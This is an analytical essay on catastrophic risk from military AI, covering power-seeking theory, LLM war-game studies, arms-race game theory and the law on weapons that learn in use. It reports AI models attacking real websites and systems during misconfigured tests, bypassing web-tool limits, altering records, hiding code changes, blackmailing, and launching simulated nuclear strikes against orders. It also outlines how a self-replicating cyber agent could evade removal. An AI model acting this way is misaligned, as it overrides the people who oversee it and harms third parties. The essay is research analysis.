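It seems fairly safe to assume that power serves almost any goal, but that does not establish what an AI would do. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three easily confused claims, each stronger than the last: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe requires the third. Thorstad, a philosopher, points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it,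 because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a situation *s* as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in that situation and V*(s) is the total reward that the best plan starting there would earn. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over all the reward functions that the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at many possible goals. Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options have at least as much power under most reward functions, and that actions which keep options open tend to be best.

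Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down is best in the two assignments that give it the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. If staying on could lead to ten outcomes instead of two, shutting down would be best in only one of every eleven assignments.

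Thorstad replies that nobody builds an agent by shuffling rewards at random. If a person values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, that is the result of upbringing and moral learning, not luck. The counting also depends on how the options are described. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever, the same theorem favours going there. A sophisticated agent would presumably treat these states as much the same, but in that case their number cannot be what matters.

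These objections succeed against the theorem as a forecast of catastrophe, but they have less force against the narrower claim that a military AI would favour staying on. Its makers do not choose its rewards at random either, and they have ordinary reasons to reward survival, range and access to information, since a weapon must be on to destroy its targets. Showing that such an AI would seize power over humanity takes a separate argument, and Thorstad is right that nobody has yet supplied a convincing one.

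Thorstad also doubts that an AI's goals will differ enough from its makers' intentions to matter. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. The documented failures mostly involve simple systems such as the one that collected keys, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it understood the moral objection, but doesn't show how it would act during a task.

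### What Claude did on real websites

Evidence on that point appeared in 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had asked several of them to attack computer systems in security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. The number of transcripts searched cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because most of them presumably had nothing to do with a misconfigured test.

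A model that believes it is in a simulation has made a factual mistake, which is different from having bad goals. Anthropic therefore edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. This weakens the case that a model that understands morality will act well. But Anthropic also found that the models never departed from the exercises they had been set, did not coordinate with other agents or hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. The models took their assigned tasks too far but did not pursue goals of their own.

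In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of milder cases from tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide that began "I may have information regarding this case". Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports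 that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases support one part of Omohundro's account, that a capable system may treat a barrier as a problem to solve. They involve no weapon, self-modification or bid for power, and a list of cases cannot show how often such behaviour occurs. The closest military parallel would be software that expands its search area or reinterprets a target list to finish its mission (level 4 of the five). Such software could kill people unlawfully without threatening humanity as a whole.

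Models have also acted against instructions for reasons other than finishing a task, but in scenarios that researchers designed to tempt them. In case studies that Anthropic published in 2026, models altered records, hid a code change and coached a human proxy. Anthropic describes protecting another model as one of the motives. In earlier scenarios, models engaged in blackmail and corporate espionage, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. These experiments show that today's models can act in these ways, but they are poor evidence of what a model would do in an ordinary military job, where nobody is trying to tempt it.

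### Could people still correct it?

A system could resist correction by breaking into computers that its owners do not control. The security tests of 2026 are evidence about that ability. Axios reported that Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had reached such systems during safety tests.

This was easier because Anthropic's models ran without the cyber safeguards that released products carry, as The Next Web notes, and were instructed to attack. The result is therefore evidence of ability, not motive. It shows that a current model can break into some real systems if someone directs it to, or if it pursues an assigned task too far, but not that a model could take over a weapon or keep control of one while soldiers tried to disconnect it.

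Developers can add controls outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier designed to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke out of a correctly configured test environment to reach outside systems, though models did exploit misconfigurations. On this evidence, people can still correct current models when they set the barriers up properly, but they often make mistakes, and an army at war would probably make more. Barriers that hold a current model might also fail against a more capable successor, so each round of self-improvement would require new tests.

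### From a runaway weapon to a threat to humanity

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues claim in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) that autonomous weapons that adapt to their environment without responsible human oversight are enough to threaten humanity's existence. They offer little argument for this, and the ordinary limits of weapons count against it. Ten loitering munitions with one warhead each can make at most ten strikes, whatever their software does, and their batteries run out within an hour.

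Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, compare the loss of a single physical weapon, such as a rogue tank or drone, to an industrial accident, because it would still need fuel, ammunition and maintenance. Greater harm would require control over many weapons or over strategic ones. Turchin and Denkenberger list military functions where that is conceivable, including early warning of nuclear attack, strategic planning and the design of new weapons, and note that each could fail disastrously without any self-improvement. However, Dubber and Lazar report that the nuclear-armed states have indicated that they prefer to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

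They think the greater danger lies in software that attacks other software. They define a military cyber agent as software that plans and carries out cyber operations without human direction. It needs no fuel and could copy itself. It could also split its model across machines in several countries and store spare pieces on others, so that the network would repair itself after defenders removed some of the machines. States have reasons to aim such an agent at electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening them gives leverage over an enemy. A small state might even build one to retaliate automatically after its government fell. The agent would not need to be superintelligent or able to improve itself to do any of this.

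There was no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed such an agent. Dubber and Lazar argued that existing AI tools could already handle every stage of a cyberattack except the last, deciding what to do with the access gained, and that the remaining work was mostly joining the tools together. The incidents that Anthropic assessed in 2026 somewhat strengthen that part of their case, since each involved a single instance of Claude working without other agents, and some models gained access to real systems. The incidents provide no evidence about whether an agent could replicate itself or survive attempts to remove it.

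Dubber and Lazar reject the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile for the real world. They argue that computer networks are easier to read than a battlefield because traffic follows published formats. They add that two crude worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, though neither could adapt. They also reject the objection that copying a large model would produce conspicuous traffic. They say that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without being detected in time, and that an agent could limit full copies to machines with spare capacity. They concede that a model split across distant machines would run slowly and might be less stealthy, but they regard this as an engineering problem that a few years' work could solve.

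The replies make persistence plausible, but they don't show that the damage would be catastrophic for humanity as a whole. Dubber and Lazar use "catastrophic" for enormous losses, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end. An agent that shut down power and water across several countries could meet that standard while leaving humanity's long-term future intact. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review, endorses their emphasis on cyber operations, but it adds no independent support because Dubber and Lazar both work at that lab.

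Their case is still more concrete than the argument about a self-improving superintelligence, because it needs fewer untested assumptions. The agent's makers would have deliberately given it a hostile goal, so it would only have to keep pursuing that goal after they wanted it to stop. It could do this without modifying itself in the sense used here, since every copy could run the same software. A rule against weapons that rewrite themselves would not cover such an agent, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities.

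## Could military competition create the danger even if weapons obey?

A weapon that follows every order can still help cause a catastrophe if the states giving the orders are afraid of falling behind. Each state hands more decisions to software, and spends less time testing that software, because it expects its rivals to do the same. This argument doesn't require any system to escape its makers' control, so it avoids the most doubtful premises of the previous one. Its weak point is the step from faster fighting to a war that threatens all of humanity.

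Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give the best-known version of the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They call autonomous weapons a possible "on-ramp" to catastrophes through malicious use, accidents, loss of control or a greater likelihood of war, though they do not think the weapons are necessarily catastrophic in themselves. They think failing to stop military and commercial AI races would be the most likely cause of a disaster from which humanity could not recover.

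### From faster weapons to a faster war

A remote-controlled weapon has to send data to its operator and wait for a command. Sauer (2016) points out in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* that removing that delay gives a tactical advantage. The advantage can be large. In virtual dogfights in 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. If one side fights at that speed, the other loses if it waits for people to decide, so it automates too and the fighting speeds up again.

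American officials anticipated this pressure. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where humans could not react fast enough, such as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the Pentagon had not worked out how it would respond. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) reports that in 2018 the Congressional Research Service thought it "possible if not likely" that the US military would feel compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons if enemy systems made human involvement impractical.

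Human review can also shrink without anyone deciding to abolish it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that operators in combat may have only seconds to check a target that a computer suggests, and that people under this pressure tend to accept the suggestion. It cites Lavender, an Israeli system that scores residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which the system could mark someone as a target. One decision about a threshold can then replace many decisions about individuals. Because Lavender is a decision-support system, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

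Testing comes under the same pressure. Klare expects states in an "autonomy race" to field weapons before they fully understand what those weapons can and cannot do. Fast retraining would make this worse. If two armies can retrain a target classifier overnight, the one that tests each version for a week will go into battle with older software than the one that tests for an hour. This is still a prediction, and neither Klare nor Grey and Segerie describe a case of an army skipping a test because of a rival.

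Even thorough testing would not show how rival systems interact, because they first meet in a real crisis. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones. The first navy's drones fire back at anything that fires on them, and the second's treat any fast approach within two kilometres as an attack. Both sets of drones pass their tests. Then a drone from the first navy swerves to avoid a fishing boat and comes too close to one from the second, which fires. The first navy's drones fire back, and others nearby join in. Every weapon has obeyed its instructions and none has modified itself, but two reasonable sets of rules have together started a battle that nobody ordered. Sauer argues that nobody could train for, test or truly foresee such sequences between adversaries' systems.

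Hendrycks and colleagues call the large-scale version a "flash war", after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Automated systems can amplify a small error faster than people can step in. But unlike trading programs, weapons have to travel to their targets and they run out of ammunition. The drones in the strait would soon have nothing left to fire. Automatic defences such as Phalanx have also operated for decades without starting a war, although they rarely face one another. A clash between drones endangers humanity only if it draws in much more powerful forces.

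Military competition is most likely to create the danger through nuclear weapons. Klare describes packs of robotic vessels that hunt submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Russia and China rely on such submarines, and on mobile launchers, to strike back after an American attack. If a swarm seemed about to find these weapons, commanders might feel they had to launch the missiles or lose them. This could happen even if the swarm worked perfectly and its owners had no intention of attacking.

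Automatic retaliation would leave people less time to reconsider. A leak in 2014 revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks by itself, which might later be able to counterattack without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast such systems with the judgement of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when his early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Protocol required him to treat the report as a real attack. He prevented a false alarm from going further by disobeying, whereas an obedient machine would have passed the warning on.

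Human control does not guarantee caution. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, and a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, had to talk the captain out of it. Human control is valuable when it leaves time for someone to raise doubts and be heard. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments make an automatic nuclear war much less likely, but they do less to prevent a leader from making a hurried decision based on an AI system's mistaken assessment.

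In the last step, states come to depend on automation. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who would prefer every country to automate less but don't trust their enemies to hold back. These leaders give up human control bit by bit until a malfunction sets off waves of retaliation. By then, a state that restored human review when its enemies had not would react more slowly than they would, and its officers might no longer know how to plan without the software.

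*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an existing American strategy to connect sensors and forces across all the services, with AI helping commanders to interpret the data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. That doesn't give AI the authority to launch anything, but it could make nuclear decisions harder to separate from the rest of an automated network. Dependence on such a network could be reversed in peacetime, since armies can retrain their officers and rivals can agree to slow down together, but there would be no time for either in the middle of a crisis.

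Competition could also push states towards recursive self-improvement (level 5 of 5). Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed, making decades of progress in a few months. That would amount to a million researcher-years of work every year, though progress would be slower than this figure suggests because experiments need computing power and time. But a state that believed, even wrongly, that a rival was close to this point would have a reason to approve its own next system with very little testing.

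### How language models behave in simulated crises

Armed forces already use language models for planning, so it matters whether the models' advice would make a crisis worse. Researchers have studied this with war games in which the models play governments or advise them.

Most of this work began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an experiment now mainly of historical interest. In each run, copies of a single model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, ran each of three starting scenarios ten times per model, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. No model de-escalated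 to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02.

Nuclear attacks were rare for most models in that scenario. They made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions and 0.20% of Llama 2's, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. They made up 7.08% of actions by GPT-4-Base, a version that its developer had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues presented these results as a proof of concept, and the models are long out of date.

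They had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The scenario was a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, in which an AI-enabled American weapon misfires and kills members of a Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions, which suggests that the models were poor at representing how particular people would act.

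Fujimoto and Benz report that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that they engaged in catastrophic behaviour and deception without instruction, and even launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. By contrast, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and reduced its escalation with two simple changes. Lowering the setting that controls randomness in the model's answers cut its average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

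Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on such models. Their result shows that an alarming score can reflect careless settings. But the larger reduction in the score came from asking the model for restraint, and a government that feared defeat might give it different instructions.

Competitive pressure had a strong effect in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Across more than 600 decisions, no model chose any of the eight available forms of concession or surrender.

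In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models, but in games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times, though in two of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the simulation's random accidents escalated to the maximum. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from other features of those scenarios. Even so, a test without time pressure would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it proved to be.

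Jensen and colleagues used a larger and simpler test. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions about them. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of answers. Every model chose actual use in less than 2% of answers. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

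The figures of 95% and 2% seem to conflict, but they count different things. Payne counts whole games, which contained about 31 decisions on average, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

A small rate per answer can therefore become a large one over a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scenarios, which put the models under severe pressure and ended every game with a winner.

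### What a simulated crisis can show

The clearest finding is that the models' advice is unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) kept the strategic situation fixed and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Even if the average answer is moderate, an officer who asked such a system once would not know whether asking again would bring the opposite advice.

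It is harder to judge whether models are more warlike than people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six current models with groups of American students who had played the same four simulations, including a US–China–Taiwan crisis and a dispute over Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Models and students both took more severe actions as the crises went on, so some escalation seems to come from the games themselves. The students' choices were neither the mildest nor the most severe. It is unclear how well students represent the officials who would decide in a real crisis.

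The format also limits how a model can respond. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions attached. The original questions offered only cooperation or refusal, which presumably made the models look more rigid than they were. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. A model's willingness to launch missiles in a game is poor evidence of what it would advise if it believed the missiles were real.

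These experiments can show that a model is capable of giving dangerous advice and which changes in wording or timing lead it to do so. The probability of a war also depends on how much authority a government gives the model and whether anyone questions its advice, so the experiments cannot estimate it.

### A two-state game

The disagreement about that probability has practical consequences, as a simple game with invented numbers illustrates. Two rival states each decide whether to deploy highly autonomous forces. If both refrain, each gets 3. If both deploy, each gets 1, because neither gains an advantage and both have paid for the weapons. If only one deploys, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each deployment also exposes both states to the risk of a shared disaster, such as an accidental war. This lowers each state's expected payoff by pL, where p is the chance that the deployment leads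 to disaster and L is each state's loss if it does.

| | B refrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | A: 3; B: 3 | A: −pL; B: 4 − pL |
| A deploys | A: 4 − pL; B: −pL | A: 1 − 2pL; B: 1 − 2pL |

If B refrains, A gains by deploying when 4 − pL is more than 3. If B deploys, A gains by deploying when 1 − 2pL is more than −pL. Both conditions reduce to pL < 1. So whatever the rival does, deploying is the better choice if pL is below 1 and refraining is better if it is above 1. With L at 100, the threshold is a 1% chance of disaster.

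At a chance of 0.5%, both states deploy and each gets 0, although each would get 3 if neither deployed. A treaty would help them, but each would gain 0.5 by breaking it, so the penalty would have to be more than 0.5, or more than 1 if inspectors caught only half of all violations. At a chance of 2%, neither state wants to deploy even if the other does, so a treaty would need no enforcement.

The difficult case is when the two states disagree about the risk. Suppose A believes the chance is 0.5% and B believes it is 2%. A deploys and B refrains, so B gets no military benefit but still bears the risk A has created. The treaty therefore has to restrain A, the less worried state. Nobody has measured the real chance, and we can't get it from the war games, so it is easy to imagine states honestly disagreeing by this much.

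Fear of defeat can make states more willing to risk disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. If deploying removed the risk of defeat, that choice would make sense to anyone who thought defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction, since 0.10 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.101. To add a milder version of this fear to the game, suppose a state that refrains alone gets −20 instead of 0. If its rival refrains, a state still does better by refraining when the chance of disaster is above 1%, but if its rival deploys, it now does better by deploying up to a 21% chance. Between these two figures, each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Reassurance matters more than punishment in that range, because two states that could see each other refraining would have no reason to deploy.

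The game simplifies a good deal by assuming that both states face the same risks and rewards and that each decides only once. Real rivals deal with each other repeatedly, so one can respond to the other's restraint by showing restraint too.

### Could autonomy make war safer?

Defenders of autonomous weapons would dispute the payoffs, especially the low value of 1 when both sides deploy. Robots can replace soldiers in the most exposed positions. Klare reports that naval analysts think the United States could buy hundreds of robotic vessels for the price of one modern destroyer, and that losing a dozen of them would matter less. Machines also feel no fear or anger, and because they have no instinct for self-preservation, they could wait before returning fire when a frightened soldier might not. Grey and Segerie describe the moral argument that banning such weapons would be hard to justify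 if they killed fewer innocent people than soldiers do.

If these benefits raised the value of mutual deployment from 1 to 4, both states would be better off deploying than refraining whenever pL was below 0.5. The case for a treaty would then rest entirely on the risk of disaster. But the benefits may not be so large. Grey and Segerie reply that programmers have trouble translating even simple rules into code, let alone legal judgements that depend on context. Speed could prolong or widen a war as easily as end it.

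Saving soldiers' lives with autonomous weapons may also make leaders more willing to go to war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an aggressive government would face less opposition at home if none of its soldiers died. They acknowledge that remote-controlled weapons have the same effect, but each of those needs an operator, which limits their numbers. If autonomy halved the deaths in each war, the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose. There is little direct evidence on whether wars would increase that much.

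Autonomy might also prevent wars by making threats more believable. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But the same lack of control makes it harder to stop a response to a false alarm. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, though this is better evidence about language models than about human leaders.

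Armed forces have their own reasons to want predictable weapons. Sauer notes that autonomous systems could fire on their own side much faster than people could stop them, which gives militaries an incentive to keep a human in the decision as a fail-safe. An army whose drone attacks its own tanks suffers the loss itself, so competition favors reliability as well as speed. This is a good reason to doubt that states would automate everything as soon as they could. The incentive to prevent accidents between rivals is weaker. An army can find out in an exercise that its drones misidentify friendly vehicles, but it can't hold an exercise with its enemy's software, and the other side would suffer part of the harm from any mistake.

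## Does existing law already forbid weapons that learn in use?

Existing law forbids some weapons that learn in use. No treaty in force mentions such weapons, but international humanitarian law prohibits any weapon whose effects its users cannot direct and limit. A weapon that keeps changing after launch can easily fail that test, depending on how far it can change. States mostly judge for themselves whether a weapon passes, in internal reviews they usually keep secret.

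### What a commander must foresee at launch

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful regardless of the particular attack, if users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first issued in late 2025, explains that an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. Its target profile must describe a real military objective, its sensors must detect the right features, its software must reliably match those features to the profile, and its warhead must hit the selected target.

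Armies can also use a lawful weapon unlawfully, so every attack must meet the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A commander who fires an ordinary missile knows the target and can judge it, but one who launches an autonomous weapon knows only the target profile, the area and the time limit. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, the last point at which a person can make the legal judgement. On this view, the commander must be satisfied before activation that any strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any point in the flight, allowing for foreseeable changes.

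This is demanding even for a weapon with fixed software. Both sides of the proportionality test, civilian harm and military advantage, depend on where the weapon finds its target. A classifier may give the same score to a tank in an empty field and a tank beside a clinic. Precautions include cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The commander may have to use another available weapon if it would let someone intervene to spare civilians. The ICRC therefore thinks lawful use requires strict limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians.

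If the weapon also learns, the commander has to foresee how it will change as well as what it will encounter. The ICRC concludes that such machine-learning weapons would "likely be indiscriminate by nature", partly because people could predict their behaviour only as a set of probabilities. That reason alone would also rule out artillery, because shells scatter. Armies may still fire them because gunners know roughly how widely they scatter and can keep them away from civilians. A learning weapon is different because its pattern of errors can shift after testers have measured it. If engineers could show that no update would push the errors past a known limit, the ICRC's objection would be much weaker.

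### What a weapons review approves

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can reject a weapon or attach conditions to its use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions, but the checklist would be useful only while the vehicle still performed as it did in testing.

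Suppose a reviewer has approved the ten loitering munitions from the earlier example to attack armoured vehicles. In tests, their recogniser wrongly accepted one civilian truck in a thousand. The approval covers forty-minute flights over areas with light traffic, which here means that the munitions see about one civilian truck a minute. The expected number of trucks wrongly accepted per flight is

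40 × 0.001 = 0.04,

or one in every 25 flights.

The enemy then covers its tanks with tyres. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* reports that military lawyers and engineers discussed this trick at a symposium in May 2025. In their scenario, friendly sensors stopped recognising the tanks and the army had to update its software. In our example, the munitions update themselves. They get a clear view of a few tanks, score them highly despite the tyres, train on those images and share the result by radio. The recogniser now finds other tyre-covered tanks that it would have missed.

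By the twenty-fifth minute, however, it has also begun to accept open trucks with bulky loads, which look similar from above. Some of them are carrying families' belongings away from the fighting. If it now accepts one such truck in five, and all the trucks on the road are of this kind, the last fifteen minutes bring

15 × 0.2 = 3

wrongly accepted trucks, 75 times the number expected for a whole flight at the time of the review. These figures are invented, and a real recogniser might shift more slowly or not at all.

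If some of the trucks were carrying enemy soldiers, an engineer might count the change as a success. But the law treats tanks and trucks differently. A tank is a military objective by nature, so its status is fairly stable, whereas a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned is a military objective only while it serves a military use. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to strike such trucks could easily hit similar ones that civilians are using to flee. Even if the munitions happened to hit only trucks full of soldiers, they would be attacking a type of target that nobody had reviewed.

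The mistake might go unnoticed. The recogniser gives no warning, because it scores the trucks with high confidence. An operator watching the video could spot the mistake, unless jamming has cut the link. Afterwards, one burnt-out truck looks like the rare error that the review had allowed for. The explosion has destroyed the changed parameters, and the approved copy at headquarters still passes its tests. Unless the munitions transmit their updates, the army might discover the change only by comparing the results of many flights.

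### When does a change call for a new review?

The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again if learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. On a strict reading, the munitions needed a new review as soon as they learned to recognise a tank under tyres. Buchan sets a higher threshold, a "material change" judged case by case. Modifying defensive software so that it could attack enemy networks would meet that threshold, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Learning to accept trucks as targets would surely be a material change too, but learning to recognise the same tanks in a new disguise probably would not be.

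American rules leave the same uncertainty. Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, and Army lawyers ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering by design, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. The Army's earlier legal opinion becomes invalid if a modification substantially changes the weapon's intended use or expected effects. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, both Army officers, say in the Lieber Institute article that the Army should work out when retraining on new enemy tactics crosses this line. Before the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called for a similar clarification about retrained models in the Pentagon's senior-level approval process.

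In the tyre case, a single update produced both the harmless change and the dangerous one. The update was meant only to find disguised tanks, so a rule based on purpose would have allowed it. The legal questions are which objects the updated weapon would attack and how often it would be wrong, and people can answer them only by testing it. Buchan argues that the material-change standard makes continuous review unnecessary. Lawyers may not need to review the weapon continuously, but someone still has to keep testing it to know when a change has become material.

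### Ways to review a weapon that keeps changing

Requiring a new legal review after each significant change works for weapons that are retrained between missions. It cannot work for weapons that learn in use unless they stop attacking while they wait for the result, and the munitions have only forty minutes to operate.

McKee and Colclough want to speed up weapons reviews by doing part of the work closer to the front. A single office reviews weapons for the whole US Army, and they doubt it could keep up with a war like the one in Ukraine, where new methods may need an answer within hours. They suggest that lawyers in combat units could do preliminary reviews, or that headquarters could approve a base system and let the regional command check later modifications. Buchan is more sceptical of local review for AI weapons, because commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge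 and have no experts nearby. A unit's own lawyer may also find it hard to refuse a commander who needs the weapon that night. Local review would still help with overnight retraining, but it would be too slow for changes made in flight.

A reviewer could instead approve limits on adaptation in advance. The reviewer would have to vouch for every version the weapon could reach before the next review, so the limits would have to be very tight. One simple limit is to keep a frozen copy of the approved recogniser on board and allow an attack only if both versions accept the target. Learning could then remove targets but never add any. The weapon would be no more likely to attack the loaded trucks than it was at the time of the review, but it would also be no more likely to attack the tanks under tyres. Armies want learning mainly to find targets they would otherwise miss, and this limit would prevent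 that.

Continuous testing would allow more. Buchan notes that Australia plans to extend legal review across an autonomous weapon's whole life, including its time in service. In flight, a munition could run each update on a stored set of test images and return to the old parameters if the update failed. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of getting 3,000 truck images right in a row would be

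0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so a perfect score on that many would be fairly good evidence that the rate was lower. On the onboard computer assumed earlier, the test would take about three seconds. The real difficulty is choosing the images. If nobody thought to include trucks with bulky loads, the dangerous update would pass. A weapon that tried many updates would also eventually pass a bad one by luck.

Someone must also decide in advance what error rate is acceptable, because the law does not set one. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* reports that none of the technical experts at the 2025 symposium would specify what accuracy to expect from autonomous weapons, even in ten to fifteen years.

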